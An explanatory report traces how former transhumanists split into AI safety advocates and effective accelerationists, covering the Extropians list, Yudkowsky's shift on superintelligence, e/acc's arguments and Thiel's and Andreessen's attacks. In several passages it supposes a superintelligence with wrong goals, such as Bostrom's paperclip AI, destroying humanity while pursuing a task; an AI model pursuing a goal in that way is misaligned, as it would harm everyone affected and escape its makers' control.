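# Who inherits transhumanism? The dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists

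## What transhumanism was, and how its followers came to disagree about AI

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence, and that they may become more than human by doing so. It became an organised movement around 1990, chiefly in California and on the early internet. Its members expected several technologies to change the human condition, including artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival). They have since split over AI. Some of the best-known people who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone came out of this movement, and so did some of those who want AI built faster. Each group now accuses the other of betraying what the movement stood for.

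### The vocabulary

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Max More (2013) notes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the biologist Julian Huxley used it in 1957 to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". More, a British philosopher who arrived at the term independently, meant something stronger. His 1990 definition covers philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limitations through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". More's definition refers to intelligent life rather than man, and this difference matters once machines become intelligent.

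A posthuman is a being with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In More's account, posthumans would no longer suffer from disease, ageing or inevitable death. They would think far better than people do now and have much more control over the form of their bodies. A posthuman is usually imagined as a transformed human, though on some views a machine could also qualify.

That second possibility is easier to understand through functionalism, the theory of mind that most transhumanists hold. Functionalism defines a mental state, such as a belief, by its causal role between sensations, other mental states and behaviour, so anything that plays the role has the state, whatever it is made of. More gives the example of a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with synthetic parts that do the same work. A functionalist can hold that the same mind and personality persist. Uploading would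 extend this idea by scanning the connections in a person's brain and simulating them on a computer, so that the person carried on in digital form. Nick Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, pointed out that uploaded people could keep back-up copies of themselves and so have effectively unlimited lifespans, provided that certain assumptions about consciousness and personal identity hold.

Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, also described superintelligence in that essay, as AI far more capable than the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific invention, good judgement and social skill. He listed it among other extreme possibilities, including space colonisation, vastly longer lives and the extinction of intelligent life. He suggested that several of them, or other changes just as profound, might become feasible within seventy years. Bostrom later gave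 the name "existential risk" to any danger that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In this report, safety advocates are people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want it made safe, slowed or halted, though they disagree about which of the three to ask for. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions.

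### From a magazine to a movement

More studied at Oxford in the mid-1980s. The Observer (1995) reported that he was the first person in Europe to sign up for cryonic suspension with the American firm Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. In 1988 the two began a magazine called *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word as a metaphor, and More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) defined it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". Extropianism, the philosophy that grew up around the magazine, is the optimistic and strongly libertarian form of transhumanism. More called it one "brand" of transhumanist thinking.

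In 1990 More published the first version of the Extropian Principles and the essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", which presented transhumanism as a distinct philosophy. The movement's first organisation, the Extropy Institute, was founded in 1990 according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, or in 1992 according to Bostrom. An email list began in 1991 and a series of conferences in 1994.

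Much of the arguing took place on that list, known as the Extropians list. *A double feature on the Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) names Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent Extropians. It also includes Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money preceded Bitcoin. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages from twenty years. Four of the most active participants in the late 1990s and early 2000s were More; Natasha Vita-More, an artist who had written a "Transhuman Manifesto" in the early 1980s; Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had joined as a teenager.

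The early movement was mostly libertarian, but its politics broadened as it spread. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants technology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association, and an international group wrote the Transhumanist Declaration. According to More, over the following decade liberal democrats, some under the label "technoprogressive", became as well recognised in the movement as libertarians. The association, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, became the movement's central body after the Extropy Institute closed.

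Yudkowsky meanwhile was thinking about founding an institution of his own. On 1 September 1999 he asked the Extropians list who had founded the Extropy Institute and similar bodies, how they had incorporated and where their first funders had come from. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, over a signature that included the words "Heading for Singularity". The singularity was the list's term for a drastic acceleration of progress, which many expected superintelligent machines to cause. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He still works there as a research fellow, according to Prometheus Root's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence but later became the most prominent of those who fear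 it.

Others also turned towards the dangers. More recalls that early discussions stressed the positive because transhumanists first had to persuade people that such technologies were plausible. As more of the public accepted this, there was more room to discuss what could go wrong, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the subject to a wide audience with a magazine article on the threat of human extinction. In a 2001 postscript to his essay, Bostrom describes a similar shift in his own thinking, from making people aware of the possibilities to taking more account of "obstacles and downsides".

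In 2013 More still counted transhumanists who were more concerned about risk as part of the movement, because "so far" they supported strong yet cautious technological advance and believed that attempts to block it would only increase the risks. Within a decade or so, some of them were calling for such a block.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared on Twitter in May 2022. It favours the fastest possible technological growth, above all in AI. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs an AI hardware company called Extropic. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, says the movement caught the attention of technology figures including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It names the field of AI safety as one of the movement's chief adversaries. Another is effective altruism, a utilitarian movement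 that tries to do the most good it can and has taken up AI risk as a cause.

### The founding texts

Both sides appeal to a small set of texts from the movement's first fifteen years. Besides the works already mentioned, these include Bostrom's papers "Existential Risks" (2002) and "Astronomical Waste" (2003), and More's Proactionary Principle, which came out of an online conference the Extropy Institute held in 2004. Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism* describes the Declaration as a statement of ethical positions on using and planning for technological advances.

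| Text | Author | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" | Max More | 1990 | To present transhumanism as a distinct philosophy of life |
| *The Extropian Principles*, later the Principles of Extropy | Max More | First version 1990; version 3.0 in 1998; last revision 2003 | To set out the values that extropians share |
| Transhumanist Declaration | An international group | 1998, later revised | To state common ethical positions on new technology |
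| *What is Transhumanism?* | Nick Bostrom | 1998, postscript 2001 | To introduce the movement to newcomers |
| "Existential Risks" | Nick Bostrom | 2002 | To define and classify threats to humanity's whole future |
| "Astronomical Waste" | Nick Bostrom | 2003 | To work out what delay in technological development costs |
| Proactionary Principle | Max More | 2004 | To require that the costs of restricting a technology weigh as heavily as the costs of allowing it |

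The Principles changed as More revised them. The Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* listed six in 1997, including Self-Ownership and Spontaneous Order. A year later there were seven, which included Self-Direction and Open Society but no longer Self-Ownership or Spontaneous Order. More wrote that the document deliberately avoids specifying particular beliefs, technologies or conclusions. Anyone who cites it for or against a policy on AI is therefore inferring from general values, and may need to say which version they are using.

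### How one network reached both sides

A few people directly connect transhumanism to AI safety. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians list to MIRI and spent the next two decades working on how to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom went from the same list to the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made existential risk an academic subject. Sandberg joined him there.

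More stayed closer to his starting point. On 9 January 2026 he, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI, about 25 years after they argued over the same questions on the list. Mindplex reported in *An extropian festival* (2026) that Yudkowsky said everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, and that advanced AI could help to prevent it. Mindplex's reporter, who writes as a member of the "transhumanist camp", describes the event as a sign of growing tension between "doomers" and transhumanists, which places Yudkowsky outside the movement he helped to shape. Vita-More was gentler, telling the others "We're not aligned" after noting that they had known each other for decades.

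Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, took part in the early extropian scene, and in 2014 CryptoCoinsNews called him "a staunch, uncompromising Extropian Libertarian". He later became chairman of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that, according to its *About Us* page, came together to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Verdon sits on the Alliance's board.

So the old network connects less directly to e/acc than to AI safety. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were on the list and later founded the institutions that matter in AI safety. Verdon belongs to a later generation, and is linked to the extropians through an ally like Metzger and a company name that echoes "extropy". The founding notes of e/acc, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted on the Beff Jezos newsletter, cite other influences. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself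 to capture energy, and they credit the philosopher Nick Land's founding text of accelerationism with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

### Three meanings of "heir"

Much of the quarrel over who inherited transhumanism comes from people using "heir" in different senses.

One sense of inheritance is descent, in which a group is an heir if its people and institutions came from the old ones. Jon Evans (2022) makes such a claim in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, where he traces today's effective altruism and AI risk movements back to a teenager who joined a mailing list in the 1990s. Dates, membership lists and archives can confirm or refute a claim of descent, but they cannot show that the descendants still believe what the ancestors believed.

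Another test is fidelity to the texts, meaning whether what a person now advocates agrees with the founding documents. CryptoCoinsNews applied this test loosely in its article about Metzger and his fellow extropians. The article quoted the Principles on open societies and voluntary exchange as the framework of the early list's politics, and added that many hard-line extropian libertarians of the time might have found such words too watered down.

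In the last sense, fidelity to the goal, the heir is whoever is doing most to bring about longer lives, greater minds and a posthuman future, regardless of their ancestry or what they have read. More's argument in the January debate is of this kind, because it rests on what AI could do about ageing. A safety advocate can also make this kind of argument, by saying that humanity has to survive in order to become posthuman.

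The same group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Yudkowsky clearly passes the test of descent. But he also wants an international treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it, and his years on the list don't show that this fits a philosophy whose Principles include a preference for "exchange over compulsion". Many of the people he influenced are even less closely tied to transhumanism. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies to critics who treat these movements as one ideology by pointing out that it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism.

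The accelerationists present the opposite difficulty, because their texts give them a fair claim to be transhumanism's heirs, but their founders disclaimed part of its goal. The e/acc notes share the extropians' distrust of central control and their faith in experiment and competition. Giulio Prisco, who discovered extropy in the 1990s and was excited by it, welcomed Verdon's movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Yet according to the same e/acc notes, e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and it is "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path forward.

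## The accelerationists' claim that AI safety abandoned transhumanism

The accusation that AI safety has betrayed transhumanism is older than effective accelerationism. A sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism made one version of it in 2015, seven years before e/acc had a name. An investor who had paid for some of the earliest AI safety work made another in 2023. Put together from their statements and those of the accelerationists, the argument runs like this:

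1. Transhumanism was a programme for faster technological progress. More's 1990 definition speaks of accelerating the evolution of intelligent life as well as continuing it.
2. The transhumanists who cared most about AI wanted superintelligence, and wanted it soon. Yudkowsky signed his emails "Heading for Singularity".
3. Those people, and the institutions they founded, now want superintelligence delayed or stopped.
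4. Anyone who tries to stop a movement's central project has left the movement, whatever they once wrote on its mailing list.

Accelerationists accept that Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of the transhumanist movement, but argue that their origins no longer count because AI safety has abandoned the movement's aims. This is open to doubt because transhumanists may have wanted speed only as a means to a posthuman future, and because not everyone who took up AI safety wants AI stopped.

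### From "un-transhumanist" to "Luddite"

Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2015, Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat when it could be an opportunity. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI given the job of collecting paper clips turns the whole planet to that task and destroys humanity almost incidentally. Fuller doubted that this was a good place to start thinking about the future.

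Fuller's standard was the Proactionary Principle, which he promotes in a stronger form than More's call to weigh costs equally. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about his book *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller said that humanity does better to embrace risk than to fear it, summarizing this as "No pain, no gain". He said that proactionary thinkers consider how to compensate for damage that precautionary thinkers see as irreversible loss, and that they believe a species may die out because it refuses to change as the world changes.

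Fuller applied this to AI using the example of the Cold War. Herman Kahn, chief analyst at the RAND Corporation, planned in detail for life after a nuclear war. The war never came, but Fuller credited this way of thinking with lasting benefits, including the internet, which he traced to the American military's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack. He also thought that a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everyone, and that a severe disruption can let survivors pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block.

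The argument depends mostly on that estimate. Bostrom's term covers only disasters from which humanity never recovers, and nobody can learn from those or be compensated for them. Kahn's example is little help if superintelligence could cause such a disaster, and if it could not, Bostrom has misjudged AI, which is a different failing from having the wrong spirit. Fuller himself wanted precaution to act as a "side constraint" on innovation, with the burden of proof on whoever invokes it in a particular case. A safety advocate could accept that burden and argue that superintelligence warrants precaution.

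Fuller also objected that Bostrom's scenario left out cyborgs. It puts humans and the machine on opposing sides, whereas Fuller expected the two to merge. He accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. This was unfair, because Bostrom had described uploaded people in his introduction to transhumanism seventeen years earlier.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, knew the movement from the inside. He began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005, according to a book quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. The next year he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became a meeting place for transhumanists, extropians and AI researchers.

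In January 2023 Thiel told the Oxford Union, a debating society, how the institute had changed. In the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalls that it had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and had wanted faster progress, with a little care. By 2015 its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he sensed that the institute had "shifted from transhumanism to Luddite". As confirmation, he read out part of an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, so the effort should go into helping it die with slightly more dignity.

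The post is poor evidence of Luddism. In the lines Thiel read, Yudkowsky despairs of solving a technical problem but does not ask anyone to give up a technology. Thiel's memory of 2015 is only his impression of the mood at the time. He would have a better case today because of the treaty Yudkowsky now wants.

Thiel has since made the charge much harsher and recast it in religious terms. In the first of four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave as examples "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He then published the theory in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, in two essays written with Sam Wolfe, the second of which appeared in 2026. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg,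 2026) explains that in Thiel's theory, climate activists and AI safety researchers are "legionnaires" who serve the Antichrist without knowing it, because the treaties and moratoriums they ask for would help a future tyrant to rule.

In Oxford, Thiel had judged the institute against its own transhumanist past. His later standard is Christian, drawn from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and Pope Benedict XVI, and it doesn't settle who inherited transhumanism. Lichtenberg objects that the framework closes the debate, since nobody can discuss regulation in good faith with people cast as the Antichrist's foot soldiers, and that it happens to condemn the people who would regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel had spoken better of his opponents on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, when he said of the effective altruists that he thought "this time around they are winning the arguments".

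Giulio Prisco, a veteran extropian who welcomed Verdon's movement, compared it to the extropians of the 1990s. In December 2023 he wrote in Turing Church that "e/acc gives me similar vibes". He argued that although e/acc was then mostly about AI, it was really about everything the extropian lists used to discuss, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, uploading, digital money and space settlement.

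Prisco knew the original movement, so his testimony has some weight as evidence of a shared temperament. But he did not accuse anyone of leaving transhumanism, and he kept some distance from the new movement. He wrote that he would "perhaps" call himself an e/acc, but that his favourite state of mind was calm contemplation of the future, which he suggested calling "slow/acc".

### Competition against central control

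Prisco recommended *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* above the movement's other founding writings. Verdon and a co-founder who writes as "bayeslord" posted it on 10 July 2022, about six weeks after the first posts about e/acc, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. The Notes contain the movement's main argument against regulating AI.

Verdon and bayeslord regard companies and states as "meta-organisms", large bodies made of many people, which compete for resources. In a market, resources tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They then borrow the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection from evolutionary biology. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members (dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w), where w is fitness and w̄ is its average).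 Selection therefore has no effect when every member does equally well, and a large effect when some do far better than others. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that a civilisation which wants to improve quickly should let people try many different things.

The accelerationists argue that central control works against this in several ways. Regulators predict the effects of their rules with simple models, because they have to understand the models themselves. They never see the whole system, and information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy. A hierarchy is also fragile, because corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Total surveillance would not solve these problems, in their view, because any model a human can follow is too crude for a chaotic system. Regulators therefore suppress variety to make the system easier to control, but over a long enough period a system that adapts will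 outperform one that doesn't. The accelerationists would let the market find uses for new technologies.

Verdon later gave an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. China set one policy for the whole country, he said, while American states tried different ones and could learn from each other's results.

Extropians of the 1990s would have recognised most of this. The argument that no planner knows enough to direct a society was common among libertarians long before e/acc restated it in terms of physics and biology.

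As a case about superintelligence, the argument is weakest in its use of Fisher's theorem. The theorem describes a population in which many variants compete and the unsuccessful ones disappear while the rest carry on. When one state adopted a bad Covid policy, for example, the other states could learn from it. Safety advocates fear a single experiment whose failure would kill everybody, leaving no population for selection to improve. Verdon has accepted part of this point. He said in early 2023 that more variance brings "more potential for downside, sure", but also more potential for upside. That trade-off is reasonable only if people can survive the worst outcome, and the Notes give no argument that they could.

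Verdon and bayeslord also want people to follow "the will of the universe", which they think favours civilisations that capture more energy. One reader commented with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The reader meant that a natural tendency is not by itself a reason to help it along, so Verdon and bayeslord need a further argument that this kind of growth is good.

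### Where "decel" came from and whom it covers

The founders of e/acc have described how they chose their opponents. The transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* records a Twitter conversation in early 2023 between Verdon, bayeslord, Andreessen (user name "pmarca") and several others. Verdon recalled that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", and that the name e/acc was a way to "troll" effective altruists. He also wanted to cheer up talented friends who had become depressed about the future from reading Yudkowsky and others.

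Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" was one of the spurs for bayeslord, who loosely paraphrased it as recommending a world government with universal surveillance. Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, therefore helped to provoke the creation of e/acc. But in that conversation bayeslord complained that Bostrom's ideas would put him in a "panopticon". He did not accuse Bostrom of abandoning transhumanism.

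"Decel" came out of the same circle's conversations. WordToolSet's *Decel* lists it as short for both "deceleration" and "decelerationist". In the Notes of July 2022, Verdon and bayeslord still wrote of "proponents of deceleration". By the Twitter conversation, they commonly used the short form. Verdon applied it both to a state of affairs, the "decel psyop" that makes people gloomy about technology, and to a kind of person. "Decels want top down control," he said. He treats slowing things down and controlling them as the same goal, because he thinks only a slow and uniform system is easy to control. Calling people decels therefore attributes a motive to them as well as a policy.

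The word "decel" also covers a wide range of people. Another speaker in the conversation described decels as typically rich and isolated from society. The New Atlantis says the movement uses the word for people with a passive, overly cautious approach to the future, and suggests that the typical decel in the technology industry is an employee of a large company who has settled for promotions. Few such people were ever involved in transhumanism, so most of them could not have abandoned it.

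By July 2024, "decel" was familiar enough to appear alongside "e/acc" in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), which defines a decel as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are developing so fast that people should deliberately slow progress down. The example given, from a TechCrunch article, does not quite match that definition. It concerns the technologists who signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the writer adds that decels "are still in favor of building new AI tech" and only want more care. The insult can thus apply to anyone from a person who wants a six-month delay to one kind of system to a person who distrusts modern technology altogether.

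The word "decel" no longer refers to a fixed set of opponents. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied it to Donald Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported.

### Andreessen's patrons and enemies

Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In the Twitter conversation he had called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" and argued that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. On 16 October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2023) described it as mainly a political and economic tract defending endless growth and libertarian capitalism.

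Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* pointed out that he was echoing the language of e/acc, in which good accelerationists fight evil decelerationists for the future of mankind, and argued that he was attacking a straw man. When the artist Grosser redacted most of the manifesto, one of the lines he left legible was "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation".

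The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", 56 by the count of the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Many are economists, including Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. Verdon and bayeslord are listed under their Twitter names, and Nick Land under his own name. The list also includes Filippo Marinetti, the Italian futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. In one passage, Andreessen rewrote Marinetti's words about poetry to be about technology. Kurzweil is the only leading transhumanist of the older generation on the list. More, Vita-More, Bostrom, Drexler, Hanson and Minsky are missing. Kurzweil also helped Yudkowsky and Thiel start the Singularity Summit, so even he does not belong to only one side.

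Andreessen's manifesto names almost none of the extropians, even though it was the place to present himself as their heir if he had wanted to. None of its fifteen headings mentions transhumanism, but one, "Becoming Technological Supermen", comes close to the idea.

Andreessen's list of enemies is more revealing than his list of patrons. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" had spread these ideas for sixty years under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management", "Precautionary Principle" and "existential risk". He and the extropians both reject the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding harm first, and Fuller has championed More's Proactionary Principle as a replacement. But "existential risk" is Bostrom's term, from one of transhumanism's founding texts. Andreessen therefore adopted one part of transhumanism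 and listed another among the ideas he opposed.

Andreessen has not moved away from the manifesto since. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted its podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

### The quarrel in Washington

By September 2026 the accelerationists' opponents had become targets of the American government. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu, unlike the headline writer at 404 Media, considers Trump to have been an accelerationist "from the start".

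Officials preferred "effective altruist" to "decel" as an insult. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. On 16 September, an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur (2026) began *P(doom)*, an essay on the ideologies of Silicon Valley, with that post. The department also used the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

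Transhumanism plays no part in these attacks. The officials object to effective altruism as un-American and as an obstacle to military and economic power. Forlini traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give a tenth of income to the most effective charities. Its members therefore had no general duty to transhumanism. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the campaign for their own reasons, but conceded that well-funded groups were also working to warn the public about AI.

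### What changed, and what "Luddite" leaves out

Thiel's own memories count against the simplest version of his charge. In the Oxford speech, he recalled that around 2003 people were still hopeful about AI but already thought a computer smarter than any human would be dangerous. He described the attitude as "we're gonna have to work really hard to make sure it's friendly". The New Atlantis dates the institute's focus on the risks of AI to 2005, the year Thiel began funding it, so he was not backing a carefree project that only later became cautious.

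The accelerationists are right that the advice did change, and the change is large. The early institute wanted to build a friendly superintelligence, while Yudkowsky now wants nobody to build one with today's methods. A transhumanist who gave money in 2005 to bring superintelligence closer would have good reason to feel that the institute had changed course.

The charge is wrong when applied to AI safety in general rather than to Yudkowsky. Forlini notes that many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do great good as well as great harm. They are helping to build the technology they are accused of turning against. The founders of e/acc don't reject all safety work either. "We think reliability engineering is valuable work," bayeslord wrote of efforts to align AI, though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

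"Luddite" is a bad description even of Yudkowsky. He wants to stop the race for superintelligence, not "to stop all science", and some people in the community around him complain, as accelerationists do, that regulators have held back better nuclear reactors. He also differs from the historical Luddites. Brian Merchant, who has written a book about them, told 404 Media that they were protesting against uses of technology that forced them into factories and drove down their wages. Yudkowsky would have the same objection even if everyone owned the machines and nobody lost a job.

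An accelerationist can answer that superintelligence is a special case because transhumanists expected it to speed up the other technologies they hoped for, including cures for ageing. Someone who favours those technologies but opposes superintelligence may therefore delay them all. This argument is much better than the insult, and it shifts the disagreement to how much harm delay would do.

Transhumanism may also never have been definite enough to abandon. The scholarly article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes it as "a distinctly schismatic discourse", in which More tries to protect his version while more influential figures, such as Bostrom and Kurzweil, contradict its core tenets. On that view, Bostrom may have moved away from extropianism, but he could not have left transhumanism merely by disagreeing with More.

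Accelerationists seldom claim to be transhumanism's heirs. Among e/acc's founders, Verdon comes closest, having said that he had "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before the movement began, but he and bayeslord contrast e/acc with transhumanism in the Notes. Andreessen presents himself as the successor to a line of economists and inventors. Thiel accused the Singularity Institute of abandoning transhumanism but did not name anyone who had remained committed to it, and the description of him as an accelerationist is Gizmodo's. Fuller wrote before e/acc existed. Prisco, an extropian who had not yet decided whether to join e/acc, states most clearly that it continues the extropians' work.

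## The safety advocates' claim that caution protects the posthuman future

Safety advocates answer the charge of betrayal by separating transhumanism's goal from the speed of reaching it. Transhumanists favoured rapid progress because it usually brought a posthuman future closer. Safety advocates consider superintelligence an exception because a system with the wrong goals would kill everybody who hoped to become posthuman and keep the resources any later civilisation would need. They conclude that the people who care most about the posthuman future have the most reason to be careful, since nobody would be left to try again.

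Safety advocates who make this argument share the accelerationists' goal and agree that a superintelligence could help reach it. They favor caution because they believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would very probably be misaligned, and that people who waited could build a better one. Someone who denies either of these factual claims can share all of Yudkowsky's values and still want to go faster.

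### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

According to the New Statesman (2025), Yudkowsky dropped out of mainstream schooling at about 11. He discovered transhumanism through Ed Regis's book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and the singularity through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. At 17, he announced two web pages in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). One gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an "Interim Meaning of Life". The other was a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day.

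Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he feared nanotechnology. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* recounts his 1999 forecast that nanotechnology would cause a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance that it would make humanity extinct at 70% or more, and he wanted a transhuman intelligence "real soon" to prevent this. So even at his most accelerationist, he was arguing from the risk of extinction. His forecast was badly wrong, which is a fair reason to be wary of his present one.

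In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an institution to bring the singularity about. He founded it the following year with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states in its own history that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to that history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his "naturalistic awakening" in the same years. He had supposed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and act on it, but he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

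Yudkowsky's new concern was public by June 2001, when the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By "Friendly" he meant benevolent, and he described the design features that he thought would produce such an AI. The full shock came in late 2002, he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would really have done. He concluded that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet."

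Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on that essay. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose to a group that didn't. Yudkowsky replied that his rivals wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, which looked to him like "automatic killers".

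At that stage Yudkowsky was asking AI researchers to take care, not asking governments to stop them. In Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law could delay AI for long. In 2020 MIRI's leaders became pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and in 2023 they turned to warning the public. That March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

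Yudkowsky therefore changed his mind about the danger by about 2003 and about the remedy some twenty years later. Thiel's story of a betrayal fits neither date. He began funding the institute in 2005, four years after it published a detailed work on making AI benevolent. He sensed a turn to Luddism by 2015, when MIRI's researchers were working on the mathematics of alignment and its leaders had not yet given up on it. He made the accusation in January 2023, two months before the call for a moratorium. Thiel is right that MIRI's present demand is far from its founding purpose, but the change of mind about the danger was public before he gave any money.

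### "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism"

In 2007, well after he had come to fear superintelligence, Yudkowsky published a short defence of transhumanism. It starts with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line. It would be good to save her, he writes, and good to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. He argues that both judgments follow from the rule that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad. By the same rule, it would be good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and to restore a sickly 120-year-old to full health, if medicine ever makes that possible.

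Anyone who denies that life is good at every age needs a more complicated rule, and has to name the age at which life stops being good and explain why the value changes there. Yudkowsky calls transhumanism simpler because it "has no special cases" and so takes fewer bits of information to specify. It also makes no exception for new or unfamiliar methods. A stretcher, penicillin, gene therapy and nanotechnology are all acceptable ways to save a life.

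He then applies the argument to intelligence. If lead poisoning or a brain disease threatened to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, preventing the loss would be good. Suppose his sister has an IQ of 110 and a treatment without side effects would raise it to 120. Someone who thinks the boy should keep his 120 has no obvious reason to refuse his sister the same score.

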